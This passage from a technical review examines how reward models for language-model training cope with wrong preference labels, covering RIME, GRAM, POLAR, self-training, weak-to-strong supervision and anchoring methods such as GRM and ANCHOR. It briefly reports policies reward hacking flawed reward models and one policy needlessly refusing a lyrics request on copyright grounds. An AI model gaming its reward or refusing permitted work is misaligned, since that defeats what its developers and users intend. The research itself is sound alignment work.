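Some methods are designed to detect wrong labels during reward-model training. RIME, a leading example, treats labels that roughly agree with the current reward model as reliable and those that strongly contradict it as probable errors. Li and colleagues tested RIME with several kinds of feature-dependent noise and compared it with methods that do not handle noise, including PEBBLE and RUNE. The table shows the average final return on the running task when 40% of the labels are wrong.

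| Where the errors fall | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| On random pairs | 309 | 234 | 296 |
| On pairs of similar trajectories | 270 | 231 | 206 |
| On pairs with similar predicted rewards | 2 | 188 | 211 |
| On pairs that score high on a mix of both criteria | 0.04 | 280 | 240 |

RIME did best with random flips but learned almost nothing when errors fell on pairs that were hard for the reward model to separate. A wrong label on such a pair differs only slightly from the model's prediction, so RIME is likely to accept it. As the model trains on these errors, RIME may begin to reject correct labels. Pretraining the reward models on unlabeled trajectories did not prevent this failure.

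The result holds only under certain conditions. On quadruped-walk with 10% errors, RIME did better than PEBBLE and RUNE under every type of noise tested on all three. Results also varied widely between runs. PEBBLE's 280 is the average of five runs, with a standard deviation of 206. Across the three walking and running tasks, feature-dependent noise hurt RIME more than random flips did in 20 of 24 comparisons at a 10% error rate, but in only 11 of 24 at 20%.

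Errors on similar trajectories can be less harmful than random flips, as the theory of close pairs would suggest. Similar trajectories usually have similar true rewards, so confusing them does little harm. On walker-walk with 40% errors, RIME scored 360 when the errors fell on similar trajectories and 120 when they were random. On the running task, however, errors on similar trajectories did slightly more harm than random flips.

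### Programs, language models and people as annotators

Tests with programmed annotators may favor features that predict motion, because the program computes its labels from physical quantities such as speed and position, which those features are likely to contain. Tien and colleagues note that the true reward in a similar running task depends essentially only on forward speed. Human annotators may care about properties that no simulator includes in its reward, and they can overlook details that a program always uses.

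Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which take both images and text, as annotators. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a small model gave the wrong label 46% of the time. A policy trained on its labels still did far better than one trained on labels randomly flipped at the same rate, with a return of −201 compared with −2,237 (closer to zero is better). Most of the model's mistakes involved images in which the pole stood at nearly the same angle.

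A larger model had an error rate of only 7%, but the policy did worse with its labels than with labels flipped at random at the same rate (−158 compared with −22). Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once, so the reversal may be due to chance. Still, both results suggest that an annotator's error rate alone is a poor guide to how useful its labels are.

Evidence from people is limited. Muslimani and Taylor report that SDP also worked with human annotators in a 16-person study. They argue that such tests are essential, citing a 2024 study by Metcalf and others in which preference-learning methods gave different results with simulated and human feedback. In the Bayesian REX study, people supplied test behavior instead of labels. One person played Beam Rider in four ways: well, badly, trying to get hit, and only pretending to attack enemies. The reward model ranked all four recordings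 correctly, but it had learned from comparisons based on the true score. Metcalf and colleagues used only simulated annotators for REED, and Li and colleagues leave human studies of feature-dependent noise to future work.

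## Language reward models trained first on unlabeled responses

Language reward models already start from a network trained on web text, so the experiments in this section train that network further on unlabeled responses. Researchers have tried predicting the text of responses, generating responses in pairs, and recognizing which responses came from the same language model, and all three improved results. None of the studies flipped a known share of human labels, so their evidence about label noise is partly indirect.

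### Training on responses without their rankings

Burns and colleagues tested such a stage as part of their experiments with weak models as supervisors. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and let it label new examples, with some mistakes. A larger model, the student, then learned from the supervisor's labels. Another copy of the larger model learned from correct labels, and its accuracy served as a ceiling. The main measure is the share of the distance to the ceiling that the student covers:

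gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The share of the performance gap recovered is 0% if the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, and 100% if it is as accurate as it would have been with correct labels. On 22 text classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than 50% of the gap. On the comparisons used for ChatGPT's reward models, where the original human preferences counted as correct, students usually recovered only about 10%.

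Burns and colleagues then added an unlabeled training stage for these comparisons. The student learned to predict the text of every response, including those annotators had ranked worst, before it learned from the supervisor's labels. They hoped that training on this text would make the relevant features more prominent, because a language model trained on online reviews develops a clear internal representation of sentiment. The share recovered rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

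Students with much weaker supervisors also began to copy their supervisors' mistakes before finishing a single pass over the labels. When Burns and colleagues combined the unlabeled stage with stopping training at the best moment, students recovered about 30% to 40% of the performance gap. Developers could not do this in practice, because finding the best moment requires correct labels.

Label quality did vary in this experiment because supervisors of different sizes made different numbers of mistakes. The supervisors erred on particular kinds of examples because they lacked ability, so their mistakes resemble feature-dependent noise more than random flips.

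However, a student can recover a larger share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling without being better protected from wrong labels. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's 61% and the ceiling 70%, so the student recovers 10% of the gap. If the unlabeled stage adds two points to both the student and the ceiling, the share rises to 25%, although wrong labels still lower the student's accuracy by nine points. Burns and colleagues gave the unlabeled stage to the ceiling model as well as the student, but not to the supervisor, so part of the reported gain could have arisen this way.

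Burns and colleagues also warn of leakage. Ignoring the rankings should keep the labels out of the features, but people or stronger models may have written some of the responses, and the student could have learned from those what good answers look like. Burns and colleagues suggest using only responses from weaker models, but they leave that test to future work. In a separate experiment with images, they trained a student whose features came from pretraining without class labels. That student still did much better than AlexNet, the older network that labeled its training images.

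### Generating two responses and then choosing between them

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, designed an unlabeled stage around pairs of responses. GRAM is a generative reward model that takes a prompt with two responses and outputs "A" or "B". It starts from a Llama model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. In the first stage, it learns to produce both responses, a and b, from the prompt x:

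loss = −log P(a | x) − log P(b | x, a).

The second term trains the model to predict one response given the other, which could teach it how two answers to the same prompt tend to differ. The pairs came from a public collection of comparisons, with the preference labels left out. In the second stage, GRAM learns to output the letter of the preferred response.

Wang and colleagues tested GRAM on RewardBench, a benchmark whose comparisons differ from the training data. The version with 8 billion parameters reached 85.1%, compared with 80.0% for the same Llama model trained only on the labels. But GRAM also uses label smoothing, which replaces the target "certainly A" with 90% A and 10% B. If z is the model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss for a pair labeled A becomes

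0.9 · [−log σ(z)] + 0.1 · [−log σ(−z)].

This loss is lowest when z is about 2.2. Training reduces any larger lead, so a wrong label cannot keep widening the lead of the worse response. Smoothing therefore protects against label errors by itself, so a fair comparison has to use it in both methods.

With smoothing, the model trained only on labels reached 80.7%, 4.4 points below GRAM. This comparison may still be inexact, because GRAM uses its own version of smoothing and the baseline appears to use a standard one. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for a model with 3 billion parameters, with the two effects separated.

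| Training | No smoothing | Standard smoothing | GRAM's smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.8% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| Unlabeled stage, then labels | 82.1% | 82.5% | 83.6% |

The unlabeled stage adds 3.3 to 3.5 points in every column, and GRAM's smoothing adds about 1.5. The unlabeled stage therefore helps at this size, with or without smoothing.

Another test suggests that about half of the benefit of the unlabeled stage comes from learning to generate the second response. Removing the whole stage lowered RewardBench accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing only the second term of its loss lowered it by 1.9. The rest of the benefit came from learning to produce single responses, which is close to ordinary instruction tuning.

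The unlabeled stage helped much more when labels were scarce. Wang and colleagues first trained reward models for summaries on 100,000 unlabeled pairs of responses from different sources, then on only 5,000 labels.

| Responses in the unlabeled stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, without summaries | 67.4% |
| General, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

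Without the unlabeled stage, the reward model was barely better than chance. Unlabeled data containing no summaries produced about 60% of the total gain, possibly because the model learns from it how to handle two responses in one input, and 5,000 labels may be too few to learn that from. Using only summaries added 7.3 points over using none, so relevant text still mattered.

Wang and colleagues varied the number of labels and unlabeled responses, but not the accuracy of the labels. According to the statistical theory, 5,000 labels with 25% flipped at random are about as informative as 1,250 correct ones. A training stage that helps when labels are few should therefore also help when random flips make them less informative, though this reasoning does not apply to a bias that annotators share.

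Accuracy on RewardBench also generally rose with the number of unlabeled pairs, and the largest gain came from the first 200,000.

A version of GRAM trained without preference labels still ranked responses about as well as the full model. Unlabeled responses don't indicate which response is better, so this ability probably comes from the instruction-tuned Llama model that GRAM starts from, whose earlier training included human feedback.

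### Recognizing responses from the same model

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, note that many rankings of responses can be reversed, so their method, POLAR, uses no criterion of quality in the unlabeled stage. It learns to recognize whether two responses came from the same language model. Each example contains a prompt p, two responses A₁ and A₂ from one model, and a response B₁ from another. The reward model r scores a candidate response by comparing it with a reference response, and the loss is

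loss = −log σ(r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B₁)).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with A₁ as the reference. The response from the same model as A₁ replaces the one that annotators chose. This requires no annotators, because the researchers know which model produced each response. They used 184 language models, including 78 intermediate versions of one model, to generate 3.6 trillion tokens (word-pieces) of text. About 99% of it is continuations of ordinary text by models without instruction tuning.

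In the second stage, annotators rank three responses to a prompt. The best one becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst:

loss = −log σ(r(p, best, second) − r(p, best, worst)).

Dou and colleagues used 150,000 of these rankings in every experiment, so they did not vary the number or accuracy of the labels. When a policy later trains on POLAR's scores, every prompt needs a reference response, which the reward model uses to determine which behavior to favor. Dou and colleagues took these references from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

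The unlabeled stage alone is not enough to predict preferences well. Given the best of three responses as a reference, the smaller POLAR model (1.8 billion parameters) picked the better of the other two 66.3% of the time before training on any labels. A simple measure of text similarity reached 65.5%, and the full POLAR model reached 74.0%.

Dou and colleagues also trained reward models on the rankings without the unlabeled stage, and these models remained competitive at predicting preferences. POLAR's large leads over other reward models at this task, such as 81.0% against 54.8% on science and technology questions, may therefore come more from the references and rankings than from the unlabeled stage.

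The unlabeled stage made a clearer difference when policies were trained on the reward models' scores. The table shows a policy's average result on 20 benchmarks after training with each reward model. The policy averaged 56.49 before training.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no reference | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Labels only, with reference | 59.45 | 60.76 |
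| Unlabeled stage, then labels, with reference | 62.60 | 63.18 |

The unlabeled stage added 3.15 points with the smaller reward model and 2.42 with the larger one. The larger model started from a network trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the unlabeled stage nearly doubled that. Dou and colleagues did not compare POLAR with a network given the same amount of extra training on predicting the next word, so part of the gain may come from more training rather than from learning to recognize models.

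Most of the gain was in open-ended tasks. The unlabeled stage added 6 to 7 points on general conversation benchmarks and about 5 on instruction following, but only 0.4 to 1.6 on coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. Simple imitation of strong models' style is unlikely to explain the whole gain, although language models grade many of the conversation benchmarks and might give higher scores to responses in that style. When Dou and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the reference responses directly, its conversation score rose by only 1.2 points.

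### Why preference accuracy can miss the benefit

A preference test uses a fixed set of pairs, many of which resemble the training data, but reinforcement learning can lead a policy to behave very differently from those examples, as it did with the robot arm that learned to spin. Preference accuracy also measures only whether the preferred response scores higher, while policy training depends on the size of the differences between scores.

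The unlabeled stage may help because it covers a much wider range of responses than the labels. POLAR's training text includes output from weak and partly trained models, some of which repeat themselves endlessly. Dou and colleagues shortened these repetitions but deliberately kept signs of them. A reward model that has learned to tell such text from a good reference is more likely to give it a low score when a policy starts producing it.

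GRAM's results fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues asked several trained policies for the third verse of a pop song. One policy, whose reward model had no unlabeled stage, declined on copyright grounds and then repeated the word "copyrighted". The policy trained with GRAM gave a complete answer. In a separate test, reward models picked the best of many responses to each prompt, and another reward model judged their choices. Reward models without an unlabeled stage made worse choices beyond about 50 responses per prompt, while GRAM's choices did not decline with up to 244.

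In a broader test, GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with those of a standard opponent. The policy trained with GRAM won 12.6% of its comparisons, while the policy trained with a reward model that used only labels and smoothing won 8.8%.

The later paper *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking mismatch between reward-model accuracy and policy results. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect subtle differences, an 8-billion-parameter GRAM model scored 68.3%. A generative reward model of the same size, trained on about a million labels without an unlabeled stage, scored 79.2%. Yet the policy trained with GRAM won 12.2% of its comparisons, against 11.6% for the policy trained with the other model. The reward models used different base networks and labels, so GRAM's small lead in policy training means little, but the other model's 11-point lead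 in accuracy brought no visible advantage there.

The size of the reward model had a similar effect in POLAR. The two versions predicted preferences about equally well, but a Llama policy averaged 56.33 when trained with the larger one and 52.71 with the smaller one.

### Quality, style and the identity of a model

Language models' responses differ in quality, but also in length, formatting, vocabulary and usual opening phrases. POLAR's first stage can use any of these differences to recognize a model, and some may be easier to detect than quality. The loss can also favor the worse response. Suppose model A answers a question correctly 80% of the time and model B 40% of the time. If A supplies the reference, then in 8% of examples A's other response is wrong and B's is right, but training still raises the score of A's response.

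Dou and colleagues give an example in which the finished 7-billion-parameter model scores answers to how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". The reference answer gives the correct number in one short sentence.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.7 |
| Correct, in slightly different words | −1.3 |
| Correct, after spelling out the letters | −6.5 |
| Wrong, in the reference's words | −9.5 |

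All three correct answers score above the wrong one, so the reward model responds to correctness. But spelling out the letters, which many users would welcome, lowers the score by 7.2 points relative to repeating the reference, while changing the number from 3 to 2 lowers it by 10.2.

The margin is smaller in an open-ended example, which asks for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. An original summary that met the request scored −6.9, while a near copy of the reference, altered to include magic and dark wizards, scored −7.7. Training a policy on such scores rewards resemblance to the reference even where a different response would be as good.

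The human rankings may not correct this, because the second stage also scores responses by comparing them with a reference. If annotators share a bias toward a certain style, features that distinguish models by style would make that bias easy to learn. In the theoretical examples, omitting length from the features protected a reward head from a bias toward long responses. POLAR's unlabeled stage may instead make the reward head more vulnerable to a bias toward any stylistic trait that helps tell models apart. Dou and colleagues did not test POLAR with biased annotators, so the size of this risk is unknown.

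### Learning first from votes

Another way to prepare a reward model is to train it first on cheap substitutes for careful preference labels. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called this preference-model pretraining and used sources such as votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A recent example is WorldPM, a reward model with 72 billion parameters. According to Dou and colleagues, it was trained on 15 million preference pairs from public forums and then on 100,000 conventional comparisons.

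Unlike unlabeled responses, votes indicate which properties people care about and whether they prefer more or less of each. But votes also introduce errors into the first training stage, which is meant to be free of them. Forum users may vote for an answer because it came early, is funny or agrees with them. Later labels may correct the resulting features unless the annotators share these habits, in which case both stages reinforce the same bias.

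In Dou and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with the larger POLAR model did better than those trained with WorldPM. A Llama policy, for example, averaged 56.33 with POLAR and 49.64 with WorldPM. The two reward models also differ in size, labels and the use of references, so this result does not show that unlabeled responses are a better source than votes.

Some methods learn general-purpose features from preference labels themselves. For example, *LRHP* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) trained a representation of human preferences on 849,000 labeled comparisons. This representation helps select data for later reward models, but any bias in the labels can enter the features directly.

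### Learning from the reward model's own labels

In self-training, a reward model first learns from a small set of human labels, then labels unlabeled response pairs itself and trains on these pseudo-labels. It therefore doesn't learn features before training on human labels, and the pseudo-labels can repeat errors in those labels.

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept only the pseudo-labels that the model gave a probability of at least 80%, added them to the human labels and retrained the model. It repeated this process three times. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

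| Starting model | Share of labels used | Before self-training | After three rounds | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 1/4 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1/16 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Self-training recovered most of what the missing labels would have added. He and colleagues varied the number of labels but not their accuracy. They warn that a model that starts with too few labels could produce poor pseudo-labels and spread its errors, though they expect the confidence threshold to prevent much of this.

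A confidence threshold is less useful against a shared bias, because a biased model can be confident and wrong. Suppose again that annotators choose by quality plus half of length. A linear head that has learned this rule is most confident about pairs whose combined scores differ greatly. If it trains on its own labels for those pairs, it learns the same rule again, however many pairs it adds. The gains in the table must therefore come from something this simple example leaves out, such as changes in the features.

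One result from He and colleagues is consistent with a bias that grew during self-training. RewardBench has two sets of chat comparisons, and earlier researchers found that one favors longer responses and the other simpler ones. PairRM, a small reward model already trained on preferences, improved from 90.2% to 91.5% on the set that favors length. On the other set, it fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. The Llama model improved on both sets, and He and colleagues suggest that larger models can handle the conflict better.

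GRAM-R² adds written explanations to self-training. Wang and colleagues first trained a separate model on 40,500 comparisons with human explanations, so that it could justify any given preference label. They used this model to generate explanations for about a million existing labels, and trained the reward model to produce an explanation before its label. The reward model then went through three rounds of self-training, each with 500,000 Stack Exchange pairs that it had labeled itself.

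With 8 billion parameters, GRAM-R² scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a generative reward model trained on the same human labels. Most of the improvement seems to come from the explanations, since a version trained on its pseudo-labels without them scored 80.4%.

To remove wrong pseudo-labels, Wang and colleagues ran the reward model several times on each pair and took the majority verdict. They also discarded verdicts with low confidence and explanations that were too long or did not follow the required form. In each round, they started with 750,000 pairs and kept the 500,000 with the most confident verdicts. Keeping 700,000 lowered accuracy, which they attribute to errors among the less confident verdicts. Keeping 300,000 also lowered it, because the model had too little to learn from.

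These steps are better suited to unstable verdicts than to consistent mistakes. A majority vote over several runs cannot remove a bias that affects every run. The explanations are not an independent check either, because the model receives the verdict before writing them and has learned to justify it, much as the participants in Wu's experiment defended choices they had not made.

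## Freezing, anchoring or fully fine-tuning the features under noisy labels

Once a model has learned features from unlabeled behavior, a developer must decide how much to let the preference labels change them. Fine-tuning can fill gaps in the features that freezing would leave, but it can also fit the features to label errors, and it can damage good features even when every label is correct.

### How a new reward head distorts good features

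A reward head usually starts with random or zero weights, because the pretrained model had no such part. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, prove that this starting point can spoil the features during fine-tuning. A small example follows their argument. Suppose that x₁ measures how correct a response is about history, x₂ measures how correct it is about medicine, and pretraining has produced the single feature

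φ = x₁ + x₂.

The true reward is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the correct head multiplies φ by 2. The labels are accurate numerical scores, but they cover only history questions, so x₂ is always zero in training.

With φ frozen, training raises the head from 0 to 2. The reward model then scores medical answers correctly too, although no label covered them. Fine-tuning instead changes the head and the weight on x₁ inside the feature at the same time. Each small step changes the head in proportion to that weight, and the weight in proportion to the head, which keeps weight² − head² at its starting value of 1. Training stops when the product of the two reaches 2, with a head of 1.25 and a weight of 1.60. The score is now

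1.25 · (1.60x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

The reward model still scores history answers correctly, but it undervalues correctness about medicine by more than a third. Training could not adjust the weight on x₂ inside the feature, because x₂ never appeared in training. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

The remedy is to train the head first, with the features frozen, and then fine-tune everything. In the example, the head would already be 2 when fine-tuning began, so the error would be zero and the feature would not change. Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on image classification. They tested each network on images like those in training (in-distribution) and on ten sets of different images (out-of-distribution), such as photographs for a network trained on sketches.

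| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Three of the ten sets account for most of the gap between freezing and full fine-tuning. On the two sets built to closely resemble the training images, full fine-tuning did better than freezing. Even when the researchers used the out-of-distribution test images to choose when to stop training, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for frozen features.

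They did not corrupt any labels, and wrong labels make head-first training less effective. After the head has learned from labels with 25% random flips, the mislabeled pairs still have large losses. A network with billions of adjustable weights can reduce those losses by changing the features, however well the head started. In tests they describe as preliminary, Burns and colleagues found that head-first training on labels from weak supervisors did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Their heads started from the pretrained model's weights for producing particular words, so there may have been less distortion to remove.

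### Frozen features stop improving early

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct comparison for preference labels in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained reward models based on Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter language model, using between 8,000 and 400,000 comparisons from a large collection called Unified-Feedback. One version froze Gemma's features and trained a small nonlinear head. The other also changed the features through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a limited trainable correction to each layer's weights. Each cell shows accuracy with frozen features, then with fine-tuned ones. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are the out-of-distribution tests.

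| Labels | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2% → 66.1% | 68.8% → 65.1% | 67.6% → 67.7% |
| 40,000 | 63.9% → 68.8% | 68.6% → 70.3% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| 400,000 | 63.8% → 72.1% | 66.4% → 73.4% | 69.5% → 71.2% |

On Unified-Feedback, using fifty times as many labels improved the frozen model by less than two points and the fine-tuned model by six. The statistical theory predicts that a model with incomplete features will plateau early, as the frozen model did here. Gemma's features evidently either lack something these annotators cared about or encode it in a form that even a small nonlinear head cannot extract.

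Freezing was better in only one case, on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 labels. That result is consistent with feature distortion, but freezing had no such advantage on MT-Bench. Random label flips should extend the range in which freezing is better, but Yang and colleagues did not vary the error rate in this comparison, so the point at which freezing stops being better under noise is unknown.

### Wrong labels can improve the features

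The case for freezing depends on the assumption that noisy labels make features worse. Burns and colleagues tested this on some of their text classification tasks with linear probes, which are linear heads trained on frozen features. A probe trained on correct labels shows how well a weighted sum of the features can predict the correct answer.

| Training of the features | Training of the head | Accuracy |
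|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's labels | New head on correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | Together with the features | 82% |

The first two heads both learned from correct labels, so the six-point difference must come from the features. Fine-tuning on partly wrong labels made the right answer easier to extract, closing 60% of the gap between the pretrained features and full fine-tuning on correct labels. The model in the second row also scored higher than the model fine-tuned on the weaker model's labels with its original head. Some of the damage from wrong labels was therefore in the head, where better labels could repair it.

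A likely explanation is that correct labels consistently move the features toward the distinction that matters, while scattered errors move them in many directions and partly cancel. Systematic errors may create their own feature, but a head trained on correct labels can give it little weight. Burns and colleagues cite a similar earlier finding that networks trained on biased labels gave biased answers but still represented the intended concept well.

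This suggests that a developer could use many cheap, noisy labels to adapt the features, then fit a new head to a small set of careful labels, which reverses part of the usual two-stage argument. However, the evidence comes from classification, and a linear probe detects only information that a weighted sum of the features can extract. The pretrained network may already have contained the same information in a form that was harder for the probe to detect.

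### Preserving the ability to write

Anchoring lets labels improve the features while making large departures costly. Yang and colleagues do this indirectly with their method, GRM, a different method from GRAM despite the similar name. GRM keeps the language model's original output layer beside the reward head, so that both draw on the same features. It minimizes

(1 − α) · preference loss + α · text loss,

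where the default text loss is

−log σ(β · log P(preferred response | prompt)).

If fine-tuning destroys information that the model needs to write the response, P falls and the text loss rises. Yang and colleagues set α to 0.01 and β to 0.1. For a response with a log-probability of −100, the text loss is almost exactly β times 100, or 10. The added term therefore works much like ordinary next-word training with a weight of αβ, or 0.001. They also tried the ordinary next-word loss with that weight, and it worked about as well.

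The default version uses the labels to determine which response counts as preferred, so when a label is randomly flipped, the model is trained to write the worse response. To test whether the text has to come from the comparisons, the researchers replaced it with an equal number of samples from web pages, books and scientific papers. The table shows accuracy on the two out-of-distribution tests.

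| Text in the added loss | HHH, 40,000 labels | MT-Bench, 40,000 labels | HHH, 400,000 labels | MT-Bench, 400,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 69.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Preferred responses | 78.7% | 73.0% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| General text | 74.5% | 72.9% | 79.2% | 74.3% |

General text, which involves no preference labels, gave nearly all of the benefit in three of the four columns and half of it in the fourth. Most of GRM's advantage therefore seems to come from preserving what the model had already learned, with some help from text that resembles the responses it will score. A version whose text loss also compared the preferred response with the rejected one reached only 71.6% on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 labels. Out-of-distribution accuracy also depended on the amount of anchoring, and was lower both without the text loss and with α at 0.1.

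GRM is one of the few methods of this kind tested with a known share of flipped preference labels. Yang and colleagues labeled 20,000 pairs with a larger reward model, whose labels they treated as correct. They then flipped 25% of the labels at random and trained Gemma reward models on the result. They used each reward model either to pick the best of up to 405 responses to a prompt or to train a policy. They trained the policies without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point, because reward hacking is easier without it.

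Most of the other methods led to more reward hacking with flips than without. Policies and selections kept gaining on the learned reward after their scores from the true judge had stalled or fallen. With GRM, the true score rose from 0 to a peak above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards. This supports anchoring under random flips. But the experiment tested only one nonzero error rate, 25%, and GRM was also better without flips, so the results provide little evidence about how its advantage changes as labels get worse.

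### Penalizing changes in the features

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, anchor the features directly. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model during training and minimizes

preference loss + λ · average squared difference from the copy's features.

The average is taken at the model's last layer, over every word-piece of both responses. Developers can discard the copy after training, so ANCHOR doesn't slow the finished reward model.

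The labels came from a small teacher model trained on half of a dataset's original labels. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons, the teacher was right 74.0% of the time, so its error rate was close to the 25% in GRM's noise test. Unlike random flips, its errors probably followed patterns, because they came from a less capable model. Le and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the teacher's HelpSteer3 labels, then tested it on HelpSteer3 and two other helpfulness datasets.

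| Training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels, no anchoring | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| With early stopping | 76.5% | 56.8% | 70.2% |
| With a smaller LoRA correction | 75.5% | 55.8% | 70.0% |
| With a penalty on weight changes (L2-SP) | 76.7% | 57.1% | 72.9% |
| With ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Original labels, no anchoring | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

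Early stopping helped, which is consistent with short training being a mild form of anchoring. L2-SP penalizes the distance of the network's weights from their pretrained values. This restrains the features less directly, since some weight changes barely affect them and others affect them greatly. L2-SP was best on UltraFeedback, while ANCHOR was best on the other two datasets.

The 6.7-point gain on Anthropic Helpful was the largest among the 24 combinations of model, training dataset and test dataset in which the model was tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Across all 24, ANCHOR improved accuracy over unanchored training by an average of 0.9 points. For a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR lowered accuracy on Anthropic Helpful by 2.6 points but raised it on UltraFeedback by 4.5.

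Weaker anchoring worked better. For the Llama model, λ values of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 gave accuracies of 58.2%, 60.1% and 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful, and the smallest value was also best on the other two datasets. Even the strongest penalty gave better results than no penalty. Le and colleagues did not try values below 0.0001, so the best setting could be weaker. Measurements of the features were consistent with these results. The most accurate model had moved further from its pretrained features than the strongly anchored models had, though less far than unanchored models generally did.

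Le and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the trained models' features, using the original HelpSteer3 labels. The probe reached 75.2% accuracy on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR's features and 71.1% with the unanchored model's. Anchoring therefore seems to have improved the features as well as the head. But both probes were less accurate on HelpSteer3 than the models' own heads, even though the heads had learned from worse labels, so the probes did not extract all the information in the features.

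Wrong labels account for only a small part of the accuracy lost on new datasets. When tested on a new dataset, models trained on another dataset's original labels were on average 5.22 points less accurate than models trained on the new dataset's own labels. Training on the teacher's labels instead of the original ones lowered accuracy by a further 1.15 points without anchoring and 0.23 points with ANCHOR. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and annotators' standards, so the 5.22-point gap has no single known cause.

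Even the 0.23 points may underestimate the damage from wrong labels, because that figure compares an anchored model trained on the teacher's labels with an unanchored model trained on the original ones. If anchoring also improves models trained on correct labels, as feature distortion would suggest, then part of its apparent protection against wrong labels is a general benefit. On the training datasets themselves, ANCHOR's models were on average 0.11 points more accurate than the unanchored models with original labels, which also suggests a general benefit.

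### Errors that frozen features reproduce

Neither freezing nor anchoring can remove an error that the pretrained features already make easy to express. Burns and colleagues demonstrate this with frozen features for a set of science questions. They built supervisors that used only the first k features and trained students that could use all of them, so a student could copy its supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The students barely improved on their supervisors and reproduced many of their mistakes.

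The researchers then replaced the supervisors' mistakes with the same number of random flips, and the students became far more accurate than their labels. In a third test, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The students recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy. Training on frozen features had filtered out the added flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

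The same contrast appears when the features can change. Burns and colleagues corrupted correct labels in several ways, keeping the number of errors the same, and fine-tuned language models on them. With random flips, the models often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, the models learned those errors much faster than a weak model's mistakes. Prompt length is easy for a network to represent, and every label on a sufficiently long prompt was wrong, so the errors could not cancel.

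In an extreme version, the researchers added a sentence to each prompt stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. Students recovered 0.2% of the performance gap between supervisor and ceiling, compared with about 20% without the sentence. This is the simplest form of the human simulator, although real preference data contain no such sentence.

### Losses designed for noisy labels

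Developers can also change the loss instead of restricting the features. Label smoothing, which GRAM uses, is the simplest option. Wang and colleagues show that smoothing by ε is the same as adding a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

−log σ(d) + ε · d,

where d is the score of the response labeled as better minus the score of the other. The penalty pushes against every lead with the constant force ε. Suppose that the better response leads by 2 points and ε is 0.1. The push from a correct label falls from 0.12 to 0.02, and the push from a wrong label falls only from 0.88 to 0.78. Smoothing therefore does little to discount a label that contradicts the model.

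That may explain why the results vary. Smoothing helped GRAM, but Yang and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy, and policies trained on smoothed reward models were especially prone to reward hacking. Their printed smoothing formula only rescales the ordinary loss, presumably because of a misprint, so it is unclear which loss they tested.

Another approach treats the model's own opinion as evidence against a label. Burns and colleagues trained students on

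(1 − α) · loss on the supervisor's label + α · loss on the student's own verdict,

with α rising to between 0.5 and 0.75 early in training. When a student disagrees with a label, the second term lets it keep its view. On text classification, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered to nearly 80% for the largest student with a very weak supervisor. It depends on the student having a better initial idea of the task than its supervisor, which pretrained features can provide. When the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, the share recovered was only about 5%.

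The method did not transfer well to preference data. In Le and colleagues' comparisons, it improved accuracy on new datasets by an average of only 0.1 points over ordinary training and lowered accuracy on the training datasets by about half a point. Burns and colleagues also tried a loss that gives less weight to labels the model rates as unlikely, and saw no improvement. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of all labels were correct, but not at 70% to 80%. Estimates of the accuracy of human preference labels also fall between 70% and 80%, but these tests used classification tasks and chess puzzles.

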